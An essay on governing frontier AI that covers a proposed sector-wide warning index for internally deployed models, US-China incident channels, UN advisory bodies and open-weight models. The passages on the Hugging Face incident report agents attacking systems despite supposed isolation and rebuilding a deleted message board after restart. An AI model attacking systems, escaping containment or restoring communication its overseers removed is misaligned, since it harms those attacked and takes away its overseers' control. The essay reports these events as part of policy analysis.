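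Agreements between companies also face obstacles other than antitrust law. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns companies about their duties to shareholders and the loss of trade secrets, among other risks.

### A warning system borrowed from banking

Before the 2008 financial crisis, bank regulators mostly checked individual banks and missed the risks building up across the system. Later reforms added "macro-prudential" rules, under which regulators monitor the whole sector and make banks hold more capital when lending grows too fast. In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) proposes a similar system for internally deployed AI models.

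Company staff, outside testers and government evaluators would report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and signs of lost control to a government coordinator. In Mehta's American version, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau would receive the reports and CAISI would evaluate them. The coordinator would pass each report to one of four specialist groups, covering hacking, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, and theft or sabotage. Each group would have measures ready, such as cutting a model off from the network, and would refer extreme cases to the National Security Council.

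A separate part of the system would require more precautions as risks grew. Its main measure multiplies a model's training computation by its autonomy and its reach, each scored from 0 to 1. A model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, with an autonomy of 0.8 and a reach of 0.1, would score 4 × 10^25. If its developer then connected it to enough internal systems to raise its reach to 0.5, the score would rise fivefold without further training. Other measures cover how consistently the model behaves under attack and how thoroughly people have tested it. An hour of testing with full access would count five times as much as an hour through the public interface.

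The sector-wide warning comes from a "Capability Surge Index", which tracks how fast the combined scores of the most important developers are rising. It also reflects models failing tests for dangerous capabilities and rapid improvement on standard tests of AI agents. When the index rises, the coordinator must respond publicly but can decide how far to tighten the rules. The companies would then have to isolate their models more strictly, slow their deployment or undergo more audits.

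One weakness of Mehta's index is that it measures autonomy and reach relative to the leading model in each. If every company's models became equally more autonomous, the scores would stay the same, and the additional tests would have to reveal the change. Reach is also hard to judge in advance. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be isolated. Mehta would set a minimum value for reach so that an isolated model isn't treated as harmless. His system would start as a voluntary pilot because neither agency can currently demand such reports, so at first nobody would legally have to respond.

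### The United States and China

During Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. In his essay that month, Amodei praised the channel but still urged the United States to pursue coordination on safety. Neither government has announced a limit on development.

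A channel for governments to report AI incidents to each other can be useful. In 1986 the Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl accident until Swedish instruments detected the fallout. Within five months of the accident, governments had adopted a convention requiring early notice of nuclear accidents. But a government can report only the AI incidents that it or its companies have noticed.

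A joint slowdown would be much harder. Trump rejected the idea, and Beijing dismissed Amodei's plan as a "Cold War playbook", as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China has reason to be suspicious, since Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips from it, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The two governments would also prefer different types of limit. Requiring both countries to wait 90 days between models would probably preserve the American lead. If both had to stop at the same level of capability, the Americans would get there first, but China could then catch up.

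Rival states have accepted inspections before. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed almost 2,700 missiles and inspected each other's missile sites. Large data centres are hard to hide, but the same chips can be used to train a new model or to run an existing one for customers. Inspectors would have to check how the chips were being used, which each side might regard as espionage. Even good inspections did not make the 1987 treaty permanent, and the United States left it in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it.

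### Secret diplomacy

Negotiators often need secrecy to make concessions. In 1962 President Kennedy privately promised to remove American missiles from Turkey, which helped end the Cuban missile crisis, and Americans did not get official confirmation until the 1980s. A channel for reporting AI incidents also has to protect details that attackers could use. But a secret agreement on the pace of AI development could let two governments divide a market, or exempt their own military models, without voters knowing.

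American law provides some protection against secret agreements. The State Department must send Congress the text of international agreements, including significant non-binding ones, and publish most of them. It can keep classified texts from the public but not from Congress. A formal treaty would need the support of two thirds of the Senate, so it would be harder to conclude than a deal between two presidents but would have a much stronger mandate. The governments could at least publish how many reports they exchanged through an incident channel and how long each took.

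### The UN bodies and countries without frontier developers

The United Nations General Assembly created two bodies in 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is where governments and others discuss it. On 21 September 2026 the panel published a brief on the Hugging Face attack. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the panel concluded that stopping this incident does not assure that people could control more capable systems. After OpenAI deleted the agents' message board, the agents built another within days of restarting.

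The panel can give every government the same account of the evidence, which is valuable for countries that would otherwise depend on the companies or the US government for it. It cannot inspect a laboratory or order anyone to stop, its mandate excludes military AI, and the United States voted against appointing its members. The dialogue can make disagreements public and help participants work toward a treaty, but it cannot bind them.

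The General Assembly appoints the panel's experts for three years and can then replace them. This is weak accountability, but the panel only gives advice. A body that could halt training would need much closer supervision, including published reasons for its decisions, an independent court and delegates who answered to their own parliaments. If the body relied on the UN Security Council for enforcement, the United States and China could each veto any action against themselves.

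Most countries have no frontier AI developer, yet their hospitals and government websites are exposed to the risks from frontier models. An agreement between the United States and China could leave them with risks they never accepted. Some still have bargaining power. The Netherlands is home to the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and the European Union can restrict access to its market. Others would need something in return for their support. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promised countries without nuclear weapons access to civilian nuclear technology, and an AI agreement could similarly offer countries without frontier developers access to safe models and help defending their networks.

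### Models that anyone can download

An agreement cannot recall a model whose weights are already public. It could stop its members from publishing more weights, but many developers would object. Willison describes a July letter in favour of open models. Anthropic did not sign, but says it has never advocated a ban on open models. Such models let small companies and poorer countries use AI without a foreign supplier's permission, so a ban would make them more dependent on the companies that had agreed to it.

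Openly published models also limit how long a slowdown can help. Suppose their developers are seven months behind the leading companies and stay outside the agreement. If the leading companies stop improving their models for a year, anyone could have an equally capable model for the last five months of that year. The gap might close more slowly, because the followers would have fewer new American models to copy. Governments and companies would still have at least seven months to repair the software flaws that such a model could find.
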